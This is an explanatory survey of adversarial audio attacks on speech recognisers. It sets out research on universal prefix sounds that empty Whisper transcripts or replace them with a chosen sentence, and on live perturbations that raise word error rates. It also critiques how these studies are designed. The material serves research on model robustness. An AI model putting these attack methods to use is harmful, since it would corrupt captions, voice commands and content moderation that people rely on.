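# Where adversarial audio perturbations are most effective against speech recognition systems

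## What is an attack on a speech recogniser, and what does "where" mean?

A speech recogniser converts recorded speech into text for uses such as dictation, automatic captions and voice assistants. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the audio designed to make the recogniser write the wrong words while people can still follow the speech. Researchers began building such perturbations for speech in the late 2010s, after similar work on images. A burst of noise may wipe out a word at one point in a recording and leave the transcript unchanged at another. Identifying the weak points first requires definitions of "point" and "the same amount of noise", and both depend on how a recogniser turns sound into text.

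### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, takes in 16,000 of these numbers per second of audio. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), it works on 30-second segments and takes a 25-millisecond window of sound, called a frame, every 10 milliseconds. The frames overlap, so a one-millisecond click affects two or three of them.

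For each frame, the software measures the energy in a set of frequency bands and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human pitch perception, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Half of the mel range up to 8,000 Hz (the highest frequency that 16,000 samples per second can represent) lies below about 1,770 Hz, by the formula in the phonetics chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Early Whisper models have 80 bands and later ones 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025), which describes a system built on Whisper. Thirty seconds of speech becomes a grid of 3,000 frames by 80 or 128 bands. Because of the logarithm, an attack that adds a fixed amount of energy changes a quiet cell of this grid far more than a loud one.

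Two convolutional layers then slide small filters along the grid, blending neighbouring frames and halving their number, which leaves one vector for every 20 milliseconds. The speech recognition chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the average length of a word in conversation as about 250 milliseconds, which is 25 frames or a dozen vectors.

The vectors go into the encoder, a stack of layers that updates each vector with information from all the others. *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) describes this exchange as bidirectional, meaning that earlier and later sounds affect each other's representations. So no perturbation is strictly local, and noise at second 3 can alter the encoder's output for second 20. The architecture does not fix the size of this effect, so it has to be measured.

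### Two ways of producing the words

Recognisers differ most in the last step. One family uses connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, which assigns one label to every frame and then shortens the result. The labels are letters plus a special blank. Suppose the labels for someone saying "dinner" come out as

d i i n n _ n e r r r

with the underscore for the blank. Merging repeats gives d i n _ n e r, and deleting the blank gives "dinner". Many other label sequences shorten to the same word, and the probability of a transcript is the sum over all of them. For any one sequence the probability is a plain product over frames:

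P(labels | audio) = p(label 1 | audio) × p(label 2 | audio) × … × p(label T | audio)

Each factor depends on the audio but not on any other label, so a wrong label in one frame does not make the next label wrong. A perturbation may still affect both labels through the encoder.

Even here, some frames matter more than others. Changing the single blank in the example to "n" gives "diner", and changing the middle "r" to a blank gives a doubled "r" at the end. Changing the last "r" to a blank has no effect on the output. Developers usually add a separate language model to a CTC recogniser because CTC itself does not learn which words tend to follow which. The language model can correct some of these errors or turn them into a different word.

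The other family, to which Whisper belongs, has an autoregressive decoder. It writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("enjoyed" may be "enjoy" plus "ed"), and each token depends on the audio and on the tokens already written:

P(text | audio) = p(token 1 | audio) × p(token 2 | token 1, audio) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, audio) × …

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes how the process runs until the decoder produces an end marker. An early mistake can now affect later words in a second way, because it becomes part of the context for everything after it. A premature end marker deletes the rest of the segment, however clear the remaining audio is. Mistakes can also affect the next segment, since Radford and colleagues trained Whisper with the text of the preceding segment as optional context. They hoped that context would resolve ambiguous audio, and sometimes it should.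 After "turn off the kitchen", for example, "light" is still a likely word even if its audio is half destroyed. Whether context repairs a damaged word or spreads the damage may depend on whether the perturbation comes before or after the words that would have helped.

Some recognisers fall in between. The RNN-transducer, a design for live transcription, processes the audio frame by frame, as CTC does, but also uses its own earlier output.

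### The perturbation and the people who make it

The recogniser receives x + δ, where x is the recording and δ is the perturbation added to it, sample by sample. Without a limit on δ, an attacker could simply drown out the speech or replace it, so attack research caps the size of δ in one of two common ways. The first caps the largest single sample of δ. The second, which *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) uses, caps the square root of the sum of the squared samples, which amounts to a cap on total energy.

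The choice between a peak cap and an energy cap affects any result about position. A peak cap limits each moment separately, so leaving one moment unperturbed doesn't allow a louder perturbation at another. An energy cap limits the total, so the perturbation can be quiet almost everywhere and loud where it has the most effect. For the same total energy, a 100-millisecond burst is 20 dB louder than ten seconds of steady noise.

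Papers often report the outcome as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of speech power to perturbation power. A higher SNR means the perturbation is quieter relative to the speech. At 0 dB the two have equal power, and at 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the perturbation.

Attacks also differ in aim and in what the attacker knows, the two distinctions used in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022). A targeted attack has to produce a particular transcript, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each sample of audio affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, and must either query the system repeatedly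 or craft the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) rightly objects that white-box studies overestimate what an outsider can do. This is less of a drawback for finding weak positions, since full access gives the clearest view of what a model depends on.

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the historical starting point. It describes a white-box, targeted attack on DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. The attack was tested on 100 recordings, with ten different target phrases for each, and DeepSpeech transcribed the chosen phrase every time. The perturbations peaked on average 31 dB below the speech, but none still worked after being played through a loudspeaker into a microphone. The attack optimised the perturbation over the whole clip at once, which determined where the changes went without anyone having to identify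 which moments were weak.

Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting because getting "test sentense" for "test sentence" helps no attacker. *TransferBreaker* (2026) disagrees, arguing that someone who wants to escape transcription, keyword search or content moderation needs only an unreliable transcript. It adds that a model which kept the correct text under every possible change would also resist targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks are the natural choice for studying where recognisers are fragile, because the difficulty of a targeted attack depends both on how easily the original words can be removed and on how hard it is to produce the new ones.

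Most of these attacks compute a new δ for each recording, but a universal perturbation is a single δ meant for many recordings. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) built one for DeepSpeech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*. They counted an attack as successful only if the edits needed to turn the original transcript into the new one came to more than half the original's length. At an average peak level 32 dB below the speech, the perturbation succeeded on 89% of recordings that they had not used to build it. On a second recogniser of a different design, it succeeded on 42%.

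Their set-up also unintentionally determined which part of a recording was perturbed. The perturbation lasted about nine seconds. They cropped it for shorter recordings and padded it with zeros for longer ones, so roughly the last three seconds of a twelve-second recording received no perturbation. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) points out that universal perturbations of this kind typically needed precise alignment with the speech. More recent work, such as *GhostPrefix* (2026), avoids this problem by placing the universal sound before the speech instead of over it, and covers CTC recognisers, encoder-decoder models and recognisers built on large language models.

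### Counting the errors

The standard measure of damage is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser transcribes it as "turn on the chicken light", two of the five words have been substituted, so the WER is 40%.

The example also shows a weakness of WER, which counts every wrong word equally. "On" for "off" reverses the command, while most readers would see that "chicken" should be "kitchen", yet each error adds 20 points. WER can also exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors. If a recogniser gets all five words of a command wrong and adds three more, the WER is 160%, so a few transcripts like this can raise the average for a whole set of recordings. Differences in spelling and formatting also count as errors unless researchers standardise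 them before scoring. Radford and colleagues found that doing so cut Whisper's WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets.

Studies of position also need to measure how much the WER rises above its level on the unperturbed recording, because that level varies widely. Jurafsky and Martin list 1.4% for clean audiobook speech and 25.5% for dinner-party conversation recorded at a distance. The studies must also align the transcript with the audio, because you can't tell from the WER which words were wrong. Two perturbations may each cause three word errors, one in the three words it overlaps and the other in the one word it overlaps and two later words.

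### Four meanings of "where"

A 50-millisecond burst of noise on the first sound of "kitchen" in that same command has a position in at least four senses.

The perturbation occurs at a particular time in the recording, here somewhere near the middle. Its position depends on the reference point. Second 31 of a one-minute recording is near the middle for a listener, but close to the start of a new segment for Whisper.

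The burst is also at the beginning of a word. Position within a word is a natural measure for listeners, because they recognise words as the sounds arrive. It may not match a recogniser's units, since a token can be a whole word or part of one.

"Where" can also mean the type of speech sound. In a stop consonant such as "k", the speaker blocks the airflow, which leaves near-silence, and then releases it in a short burst. Fricatives such as "s" and "sh" are sustained hisses. Vowels are generally louder and longer than consonants, and each vowel tends to form a peak in a plot of intensity against time.

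Finally, "where" can mean the frequency band that the noise occupies. In an example analysed by Jurafsky and Martin, the energy of the vowel in "had" is concentrated near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 Hz. Noise near one of those peaks overlaps with much more speech energy than noise between them. The recording channel also matters, because telephone lines carry little above 4,000 Hz and a perturbation above that frequency would not reach the recogniser.

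These senses of "where" overlap in ordinary speech, so results are easy to misread. If most words in a test set begin with consonants, word beginnings may appear vulnerable only because consonants are. If the recordings are short commands that open with a verb, an effect found in the first half-second may be due to the verbs. An experiment separates the senses only if it varies one and holds the others constant, for instance by comparing the same consonant at the start and end of words.

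### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose an experimenter adds the same 45 dB noise to a vowel at 70 dB and a fricative at 55 dB. The local SNR, meaning the ratio over just one stretch of audio, is 25 dB for the vowel and 10 dB for the fricative. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, it raises the vowel's total energy by about 0.01 dB and the fricative's by about 0.4 dB, which is roughly thirty times as much on the logarithmic scale that the encoder receives.

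The experimenter could instead hold the local SNR constant. The table shows what each rule implies, using illustrative levels. The third row adds the near-silent part of a stop consonant.

| Sound | Speech level | Local SNR with noise at 45 dB | Noise level for a local SNR of 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 70 dB | 25 dB | 60 dB |
| Fricative | 55 dB | 10 dB | 45 dB |
| Closure of a stop | 35 dB | −10 dB | 25 dB |

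The two rules can rank the same positions in opposite orders. With equal noise, quiet sounds have a lower SNR, so they will tend to look fragile. With equal local SNR, the vowel receives noise 15 dB stronger than the fricative does, about thirty times the power, and may well look more fragile. The first rule shows where a perturbation of a given loudness does most harm, while the second comes closer to showing which sounds recognition depends on most. A third rule would keep the noise equally audible at every position by setting it relative to the masking threshold, the level below which louder speech nearby hides the noise from a listener.

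A single figure for a perturbation's relative loudness over a whole recording hides how much it varies from sound to sound. Carlini and Wagner, and later Neekhara and colleagues, compared the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the speech, which will usually fall in a vowel. A perturbation 31 dB below that vowel is only about 16 dB below a fricative that is 15 dB quieter than the vowel.

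Comparisons between positions must also account for duration. A perturbation of 100 milliseconds can cover a short consonant completely but leave most of a long vowel clean, so using the same duration for every sound can make long sounds seem more robust. Scaling the perturbation to the length of each sound removes that advantage but adds more total noise to the vowel. The most informative studies fix both length and level, state which rule they followed, and repeat the test with ordinary random noise at the same place. Neekhara and colleagues ran a similar control on whole recordings and found random noise of equal peak size far less damaging than their universal perturbation. Running this control at each position would distinguish places where any noise does harm from places where only a carefully shaped perturbation does.

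## Is the start, middle or end of a recording most vulnerable?

The clearest evidence suggests that the start is most vulnerable in Whisper and other recognisers that write one token at a time. A sound lasting less than a second, placed just before the speech, can leave the transcript empty. It is much less certain that the start is also the weakest point for CTC recognisers. Most of the experiments put the perturbation only at the start, so they show that the start is vulnerable but not that it is more vulnerable than the middle or end.

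### How a short sound can empty a transcript

Before Whisper writes any text, its decoder receives a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the transcript, the language and the task (transcription or translation). The decoder then gives every token in its vocabulary, including words and a marker that ends the transcript, a probability of coming next. The end marker normally has a very low probability while there is speech left to write. If a sound makes the end marker more likely than every other token before the decoder writes the first word, the transcript is empty.

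Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for such a sound. They used a universal perturbation lasting 0.64 seconds and joined it to the front of each recording instead of mixing it with the speech. Writing a for the added sound and x₁ to x_J for the training recordings, they searched for the a that maximises

P(end marker first | a, then x₁) × P(end marker first | a, then x₂) × … × P(end marker first | a, then x_J)

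Several of these factors are small for a sound that works on only some recordings, so the product is larger for a sound that works on nearly all recordings.

They trained one sound per model on audiobook recordings and tested it on nearly 3,000 others. Across eight Whisper models, from the smallest up to medium, the sounds left between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts empty. Without the added sound, the transcripts averaged almost 18 words. The same sounds also emptied at least 92% of transcripts for TED talks, television broadcasts and Common Voice clips, none of which were used in training.

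A random sound in the same place had no effect, so the beginning of a recording is vulnerable only when the sound has the right shape to trigger the end marker. Whisper's separate check for the absence of speech did not activate on any of the recordings, so it had not classified them as silence.

Raina and colleagues also measured how sensitive the first token's probability was to small changes in each part of the audio. On the tiny model, when the attack worked, sensitivity averaged 835 for the added sound and about 5 for the speech. When it failed, the figures were 101 for the added sound and 192 for the speech. This fits the idea that the added sound controls which token the model chooses first, although a sound trained to influence that choice would probably score highly anyway.

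All eight models are vulnerable at the same position, but a sound that works on one may fail on another. A sound trained on Whisper tiny emptied no transcripts on the base, small or medium models, and one trained on medium failed on the three smaller ones. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end marker having no pronunciation, unlike a word. Models trained on speech should represent the sound of "zoo" similarly, but each can represent the end marker in its own way. Training one sound on several models at once helped a little. A single sound worked on the English-only tiny and medium models, but none worked on every model in the group.

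How well the sounds work also depends on the task. When the models translated French, German, Russian or Korean instead of transcribing English, the sounds still made over 94% of the tiny model's outputs empty. For the medium model, the figure fell to between 10% and 51%, depending on the language.

In the English tests, the few recordings on which the attack failed were mostly long. For Whisper medium, they averaged 43 words, against 17 for the rest, and most of the errors in their transcripts were missing words. One possible reason for the failures is that a recording longer than 30 seconds has a second segment with no added sound in front of it. This could explain some of the failures on the tiny model, where these recordings averaged 75 words, or roughly 26 seconds at the test set's average reading speed. It is unlikely to explain most of the failures on medium, where the recordings averaged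 about 15 seconds.

Triggering the end marker near the start of a recording also does more damage because the decoder leaves out more words. If it transcribes the first k words of an n-word recording correctly and then stops, the WER is (n − k)/n. In a 20-word recording, stopping after two words gives a WER of 90%, and stopping after eighteen gives 10%. This difference exists whether or not the later audio is harder to attack.

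### Moving the sound away from the start

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* tests position directly by inserting a shorter and quieter sound, lasting 0.4 seconds, at different points within the first second of TED talk recordings. The recognisers were the English-only tiny and small versions of Whisper. The attack worked best at the very start, with some sign of an improvement at around 0.2 seconds.

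The test covered only insertion points within the first second, because a later one could fall after the end of a short recording, with silence in between. It therefore doesn't show whether a sound inserted five seconds in, or on the last word, would do more or less damage. Most of the results also come from single runs on a small part of the dataset, so the improvement at 0.2 seconds may be due to chance.

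The attack's goal also limits the result. Training rewarded only sounds that made the end marker the first token, so the experiment tested where a sound best prevents a transcript from starting. A sound in the middle might cut the transcript short or garble the next few words, but both outcomes would count as failures because the metric was the share of empty transcripts.

### Larger models and other goals

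A speech language model passes the output of a speech encoder to a large language model, which can transcribe the audio or follow another instruction about it. It also writes one token at a time and has an end marker. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* reports the same kind of attack on two of these models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. The table gives the percentage of transcripts that were empty.

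| Length of added sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy search | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy search | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1.6 s | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 s | 100 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 s | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.1 |

A perturbation long enough to make Whisper return empty transcripts almost never did so with these two models, although it raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 6.6% to 22.1% with greedy search. The paper attributes the difference to size, since both models are about nine times as large as Whisper medium.

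Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, so it can't undo a bad first choice. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts (five in these tests) and compares their overall scores, so a normal transcript can still beat the empty one. Beam search more than halved the success rate of the 3.2-second sound on Granite-Speech. But it made almost no difference on Qwen2-Audio, and Raina and colleagues had also used a beam of five in their Whisper tests, so the importance of the first token doesn't depend on greedy search alone.

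*GhostPrefix* covers 13 models, including Whisper large-v3 and its faster "turbo" version, and goals other than silence, such as replacing the entire transcript with a chosen sentence. The added sound leads the decoder to write that sentence and then the end marker, so it never transcribes what the speaker said. On eight autoregressive models, the output exactly matched the chosen sentence for 84% to 99.6% of recordings, with the lowest rate on Whisper large-v3. The paper reports an average of 93.4%, but the figures in its table average 94.4%.

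Another goal was to make the transcript as wrong as possible. On the six Whisper models, the word error rate (WER) was between 100% and 103%; an empty transcript would score 100%. On two models from Meta's Omnilingual family that use a language model as the decoder, WER reached 151% and 181%, which requires many inserted words.

These results also show that how vulnerable a position appears can depend heavily on the method of attack. When the researchers trained the sound to change Whisper large-v3's output tokens, the WER was only 16%. When they trained it to shift the encoder's internal vectors as far as possible from their normal values, the WER rose to 103% with the sound in the same place. With only the token method, large-v3 would have seemed fairly robust at the start of a recording. Other positions that look safe after one kind of attack may also be vulnerable to another.

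All of these attacks required full access to the model during training. *GhostPrefix* tested only English and did not systematically compare positions.

### Is the start special for CTC recognisers too?

A CTC recogniser is likely to respond differently because it has no end marker that could stop it from labelling the rest of the audio. To empty its transcript, a sound at the start would have to change the label of every later frame to a blank, and it could do so only through the encoder.

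*GhostPrefix* comes closest to a direct comparison, with an attack meant to add the phrase "Give me a wrong answer" to the start of an otherwise normal transcript. The attack worked on all five CTC models, for 94% to 99.9% of recordings, and the rest of the transcript differed from the model's usual output by a WER of only 1% to 4%. On the Whisper models this WER was 10% to 21%, even though the training had penalised changes to the rest of the transcript. But it was about 2% on the two Omnilingual models with autoregressive decoders, so a sound at the start doesn't always disturb what follows in an autoregressive model.

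In the CTC models, the added phrase probably comes almost entirely from the frames that the added sound occupies. Wav2vec 2.0, the CTC recogniser in three of the five cases, produces about 50 labels per second, so the phrase's 22 characters, including spaces, need at least 0.44 seconds. When the researchers shortened the sound to half a second, it still worked on 90% of recordings for one wav2vec 2.0 model but only 8% for another. At a quarter of a second, it failed completely on both. These results are consistent with a purely local effect but don't prove it, because the quarter-second sound also failed almost completely on the two Whisper models.

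*GhostPrefix* argues that a CTC model confines the influence of a short sound, while an autoregressive decoder carries it forward. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it fully. It trained 29 sounds: one for each of the 13 models to add the phrase, and two for each of the eight autoregressive models, one to replace the entire transcript and one to ruin it. It trained none to replace or ruin a CTC model's entire transcript, so the view that CTC resists such attacks is inferred from the architecture, not from attacks that failed.

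The most vulnerable part of a recording is harder to predict for an RNN-transducer. Because the model reuses its earlier output, an error at the start could carry into later words, but each new frame of audio may help it recover. Raina and colleagues mention earlier work that extended universal attacks to this design. To find out whether the start is most vulnerable, researchers would need to place the same perturbation at different points in the recording, as in the one-second test on Whisper.

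### Attacking speech while someone is talking

An attacker can't hear the upcoming words in live speech, but a universal sound avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on them. In one *GhostPrefix* test, five people spoke freely near a laptop running Whisper base while a loudspeaker played the sound, either as they began to speak or during natural pauses. The attack worked across all five speakers. But the paper reports the results by speaker, so they don't show whether a pause mid-conversation is as vulnerable as the beginning.

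A perturbation tailored to the speech may do more damage, but the attacker has to listen first and so cannot disturb the opening. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of attack in *Hearing the Unspoken*. The attacker hears the first one to four seconds of each recording, waits up to a second for the computation, and then perturbs only the next three seconds. The main target was the large version of wav2vec 2.0, which has a WER of 2% on the same audiobook recordings without an attack. The researchers set the SNR at 20 dB within the three perturbed seconds.

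Their own attack, Semantic Gambit, transcribes the opening and has a language model (Llama 3) predict the next words. A second network then uses the audio, the transcript and the prediction to generate the perturbation. They compared it with attacks that had either more or less information. The table shows the WER over whole recordings after a one-second opening.

| Attack | Information about the recording | WER with no delay | WER with a one-second delay |
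|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | None | 17.4% | 17.2% |
| Earlier live attack | Audio of the opening | 12.2% | 5.3% |
| Semantic Gambit without text | Audio of the opening | 15.2% | 14.5% |
| Semantic Gambit | Audio and transcript of the opening, predicted next words | 35.6% | 18.9% |
| Semantic Gambit with actual words | Audio and transcript of the opening, recogniser's transcript of the next three seconds | 23.5% | 21.4% |
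| Offline attack | Complete recording and correct transcript | 17.0% | 14.6% |

White noise of the same strength changed the word error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so the damage came from the shape of the perturbations.

Xie and colleagues read the comparison as evidence that attacks get stronger with more information. Text clearly helped when there was no delay, raising the average WER across the four opening lengths from 15.6% to 27.9%. But the offline attack had all the information that the live ones had and more, and it still reached only 17.0%. That score must reflect its search method, which took 40 small steps per recording, so it can't be the most an attack could achieve. Supplying the actual words also worked less well than supplying predicted ones when there was no delay, which suggests that the prediction's accuracy is not what matters. The researchers did not test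 the transcript of the opening on its own, so it is unclear how much the prediction adds.

The 35.6% is also not achievable in live use. Semantic Gambit took 0.66 seconds on average to produce a perturbation, nearly all of it spent on the language model. With a one-second delay, its WER was 18.9%, less than two percentage points higher than with a universal perturbation, which requires no listening. With a half-second delay, the version without text did better (19.6%) than the full version (16.3%).

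### Does clean speech protect what comes after it?

Semantic Gambit became less effective as the clean opening got longer. With no delay, the WER was 35.6% after one second of clean speech, 32.7% after two, 22.7% after three and 20.6% after four. Xie and colleagues suggest that predicted words may be less useful further into a recording, and that a longer stretch of clean speech may help the recogniser interpret what follows. If clean speech does help, the start would be vulnerable even for a recogniser with no end marker, because the first words have no earlier speech before them.

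The offline attack gives a better test of this than Semantic Gambit does. It uses no predicted words, and the opening and the delay affect it only by moving the three-second window. Its WER fell steadily as the window moved later:

| Start of the three-second window | WER of the offline attack |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.0% |
| 2 s | 14.5–14.6% |
| 3 s | 13.2% |
| 4 s | 12.0–12.2% |
| 5 s | 11.6% |

However, the set of recordings changed with the position because each recording had to be long enough to contain the window. The earliest position used 1,850 recordings of at least four seconds, and the latest used 859 of at least eight. WER counts all the words in a recording, including those outside the window, so the same number of errors produces a lower WER in a longer recording. Length can have a large effect. In Semantic Gambit's strongest test, the median WER was 93% for recordings of 6 to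 15 words and 27% for longer ones.

A rough calculation suggests that recording length, rather than clean speech, explains most of the offline attack's decline. If the 859 longest recordings averaged 13 seconds, all 1,850 would average about 9 seconds. An attack that caused the same number of errors per recording in both sets would then have a WER about 30% lower on the 859 longest. The offline attack's WER, after subtracting the errors made without any attack, fell by 36%.

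Semantic Gambit's decline was steeper, at about 45% as the opening grew from one second to four. By the same calculation, length would account for a decline of about 24%. Clean speech and the text could each explain some of the rest. But the figure for the version without text rose from 15.2% after one second to 19.9% after four, which is hard to reconcile with strong protection from clean speech.

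Counting only the errors inside the three-second window would remove most of the problem with length. Xie and colleagues report this measure for perturbations trained on one CTC recogniser and tested on another. With no delay, perturbations trained on wav2vec 2.0 and tested on HuBERT, a similar model, produced a median WER in the window of 56% after a one-second opening and 14% after a four-second one. For perturbations trained on HuBERT and tested on wav2vec 2.0, the medians for the four openings were 40%, 11%, 33% and 33%. With a delay, WER did not fall steadily as the opening lengthened for either pair. The researchers trained a separate network for each combination of opening and delay, so differences between training runs may explain some of this variation. Clean speech may still protect later words, but a convincing test would use the same recordings at every position and count errors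 only within the window.

The same perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper small, whose WER never rose above 5.3%, compared with about 4% without an attack. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper can use clean speech on both sides of the damaged stretch, and that its decoder can fill gaps from context. They also point out that it represents sound differently from the recognisers used in training. The perturbations therefore don't transfer to Whisper small, but we can't tell from this test which positions would be vulnerable to perturbations trained on Whisper itself.

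### The end of the recording

None of these experiments measured position from the end of the recording. The latest window in *Hearing the Unspoken* ran from five to eight seconds. This window included the final words of the shortest recordings, but the paper doesn't report results for those recordings separately.

With an autoregressive decoder, an error near the end of a recording can affect few later words, and an early end marker there deletes very little. A perturbation that kept the decoder from choosing the end marker when the speech finished could do more harm, because the decoder might go on adding words that nobody said. A fair comparison of the start, middle and end would therefore have to include attacks that lengthen the transcript as well as attacks that cut it short.

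## Which speech sounds and words are easiest to disrupt, and how far does the error spread?

Vowels seem to be the easiest sounds to disrupt when an attack removes a sound's weaker frequencies, perhaps partly because they last longer and have more energy than most consonants. At least one other kind of change affects all sounds about equally. Long and uncommon words seem to fail more readily than short and common ones. On some older recognisers, changing a single sound ruined the transcription of the whole sentence, including the words before that sound.

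### How the classes of sound differ

In a vowel, the tongue and jaw shape the throat and mouth into resonating chambers that strengthen some frequencies far more than others. Phoneticians call these frequencies formants and number them from lowest to highest. The first two are the most important for telling vowels apart.

The hiss of a fricative comes from air forced through a narrow gap. It covers a wide range of frequencies, mostly above 1,000 Hz, without the sharp peaks of a vowel. Sibilants such as "s" and "sh" have stronger and more concentrated energy than other fricatives such as "f" and "th".

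The burst in a stop, such as "b" or "t", covers many frequencies. An affricate, such as "ch", is a stop that runs into a fricative. In a nasal, such as "m" or "n", the air leaves through the nose, which makes the sound quieter and leaves mostly low frequencies. Glides, such as "y" and "l", sound similar to vowels but act as consonants.

### Deleting the weak parts of one sound

In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) tested an attack on thousands of single sounds. The attack splits the audio into components, deletes the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest, without adding noise. They reasoned that people hardly hear the weak components, while a recogniser may have learned to depend on them.

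They split the audio in two ways. The discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, treats a stretch of N samples as a sum of pure tones. For the tone that completes k cycles within the stretch, the number f_k gives the strength and timing:

f_k = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

Deleting a tone means setting its f_k to zero. The perturbation δ is then the deleted tones with their sign reversed, and its energy is the sum of |f_k|² over those tones, divided by N.

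The other method, singular spectrum analysis (SSA), derives its components from the audio itself rather than using a fixed set of tones. A few components capture the main patterns, and the others hold smaller variations. A single component can contain many frequencies.

Abdullah and colleagues used 240 recordings by 24 speakers, containing 7,600 phonemes, from TIMIT, a collection of read American English in which every phoneme has a marked start and end. In each test, they altered only one phoneme and searched for the smallest deletion that changed the transcript. The recognisers included two services from Google, Facebook's Wit, two open versions of Deep Speech, and CMU Sphinx, which relies on older statistical methods. All of them predate Whisper.

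With the DFT, vowels needed smaller deletions than other sounds, and altering them changed the transcript more often. Abdullah and colleagues report this pattern for every recogniser they tested, but of the two rankings in the published version of their paper, Google's shows it more clearly than Wit's. For Google's standard service, all 20 vowel categories are among the 28 most vulnerable of 51 sounds. For Wit, the top 22 sounds include 13 vowels, but also "b", "ch", four nasals and the middle consonant of "measure". The chart lists these 22 by class, from stops to vowels, which suggests that they may all have had the same success rate. The vowel in "boy" comes fifth from last in Wit's ranking.

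Some of the rankings must be based on very few examples. The middle consonant of "measure", for example, is rare in English, and it ranks last for Google's service but in the top group for Wit.

With SSA, the pattern disappeared, and all phonemes needed about the same degree of deletion. Abdullah and colleagues offer two reasons. Recognisers often compute their features with the DFT, so deleting DFT components directly alters the features they have learned to use, whereas deleting an SSA component doesn't guarantee that any one frequency disappears. The researchers also suggest that recognisers overfit to vowels, which are common and have regular formants.

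The results support the claim that these recognisers were sensitive to losing the weaker frequencies within a vowel. If they simply depended more on vowels than on consonants, damage to a vowel should have mattered more under both methods. Sensitivity to lost frequencies does not necessarily make vowels the best place to add noise.

### Do vowels fail because they are long and loud?

Part of the DFT result may come from the rule for deleting components. In a related test, Abdullah and colleagues deleted every component below a given percentage of the strongest one, but they describe the search in terms of the number of components kept. These two rules affect sounds with peaked and flat spectra very differently.

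Suppose a vowel has ten components with strengths 100, 60, 12, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a fricative has ten with strengths 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7. The table shows which components each rule would delete.

| Rule | Vowel | Fricative |
|---|---|---|
| Delete components below 15% of the strongest | 8 components, 3% of the energy | Nothing |
| Delete the weaker half of the components | 5 components, 0.6% of the energy | 5 components, 37% of the energy |

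Under the first rule, a small threshold reduces the vowel to its formants and leaves the fricative intact, so vowels would appear fragile even if recognisers treated all sounds alike. Under the second rule, the fricative loses much more. If the phoneme test used the first rule, the shape of the vowel's spectrum could explain much of the result.

Length may also matter, because the test altered each phoneme from start to finish and so changed more of the audio in a long vowel than in a short consonant. A cruder test on Google's standard service suggests that the amount of altered audio makes a difference. It replaced samples within a phoneme with the highest value in the recording. Replacing 1% of the samples changed the transcript in 10% of cases, and replacing all of them changed it in 43%.

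The ranking for Google's service is also consistent with an effect of length. The vowels of "boat", "bout", "bat" and "bait" are near the top, while the three lowest-ranked vowels are all short and unstressed, like the first vowel of "about". "Sh", a fairly long consonant, ranks eighth, and the very short tap that many Americans use in the middle of "ladder" is fifth from the bottom. But stressed vowels are louder and clearer than unstressed ones, so the pattern can't be attributed to length alone.

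Loudness matters because a deletion rule tied to a sound's strongest component removes more energy from a louder sound. If two sounds had spectra of the same shape but one was 15 dB louder, the deleted part would also be 15 dB louder, so the local SNR would be nearly the same. Separating these explanations would require altering equal lengths of long vowels, short vowels and consonants, first at equal absolute levels and then at equal local SNR.

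### How far does one altered sound spread?

A second experiment by Abdullah and colleagues did use equal lengths, but its purpose was to test how altering one sound affects the transcription of the rest of the sentence. They deleted half of the components in a single 31-millisecond window and compared the resulting transcript with that of the original recording.

Their measure was cosine similarity. It counts how often each word occurs in each transcript, treats the two sets of counts as vectors x and y, and computes

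similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Two transcripts score 1 if they have the same words and 0 if they have none in common. "Turn off the kitchen light" and "turn on the chicken light" share three of their five words, so they score 0.6.

| Recogniser | Average similarity after altering one sound |
|---|---|
| Wit | 0.36 |
| Deep Speech 1 | 0.40 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.70 |
| Google's standard service | 0.78 |

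The preprint reports no relation between phoneme type and similarity score, though the published version omits this passage. So vowels no longer stood out when every sound received a window of the same length, as we would expect if length had caused the earlier difference. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the deletion rule and the damage measure had also changed.

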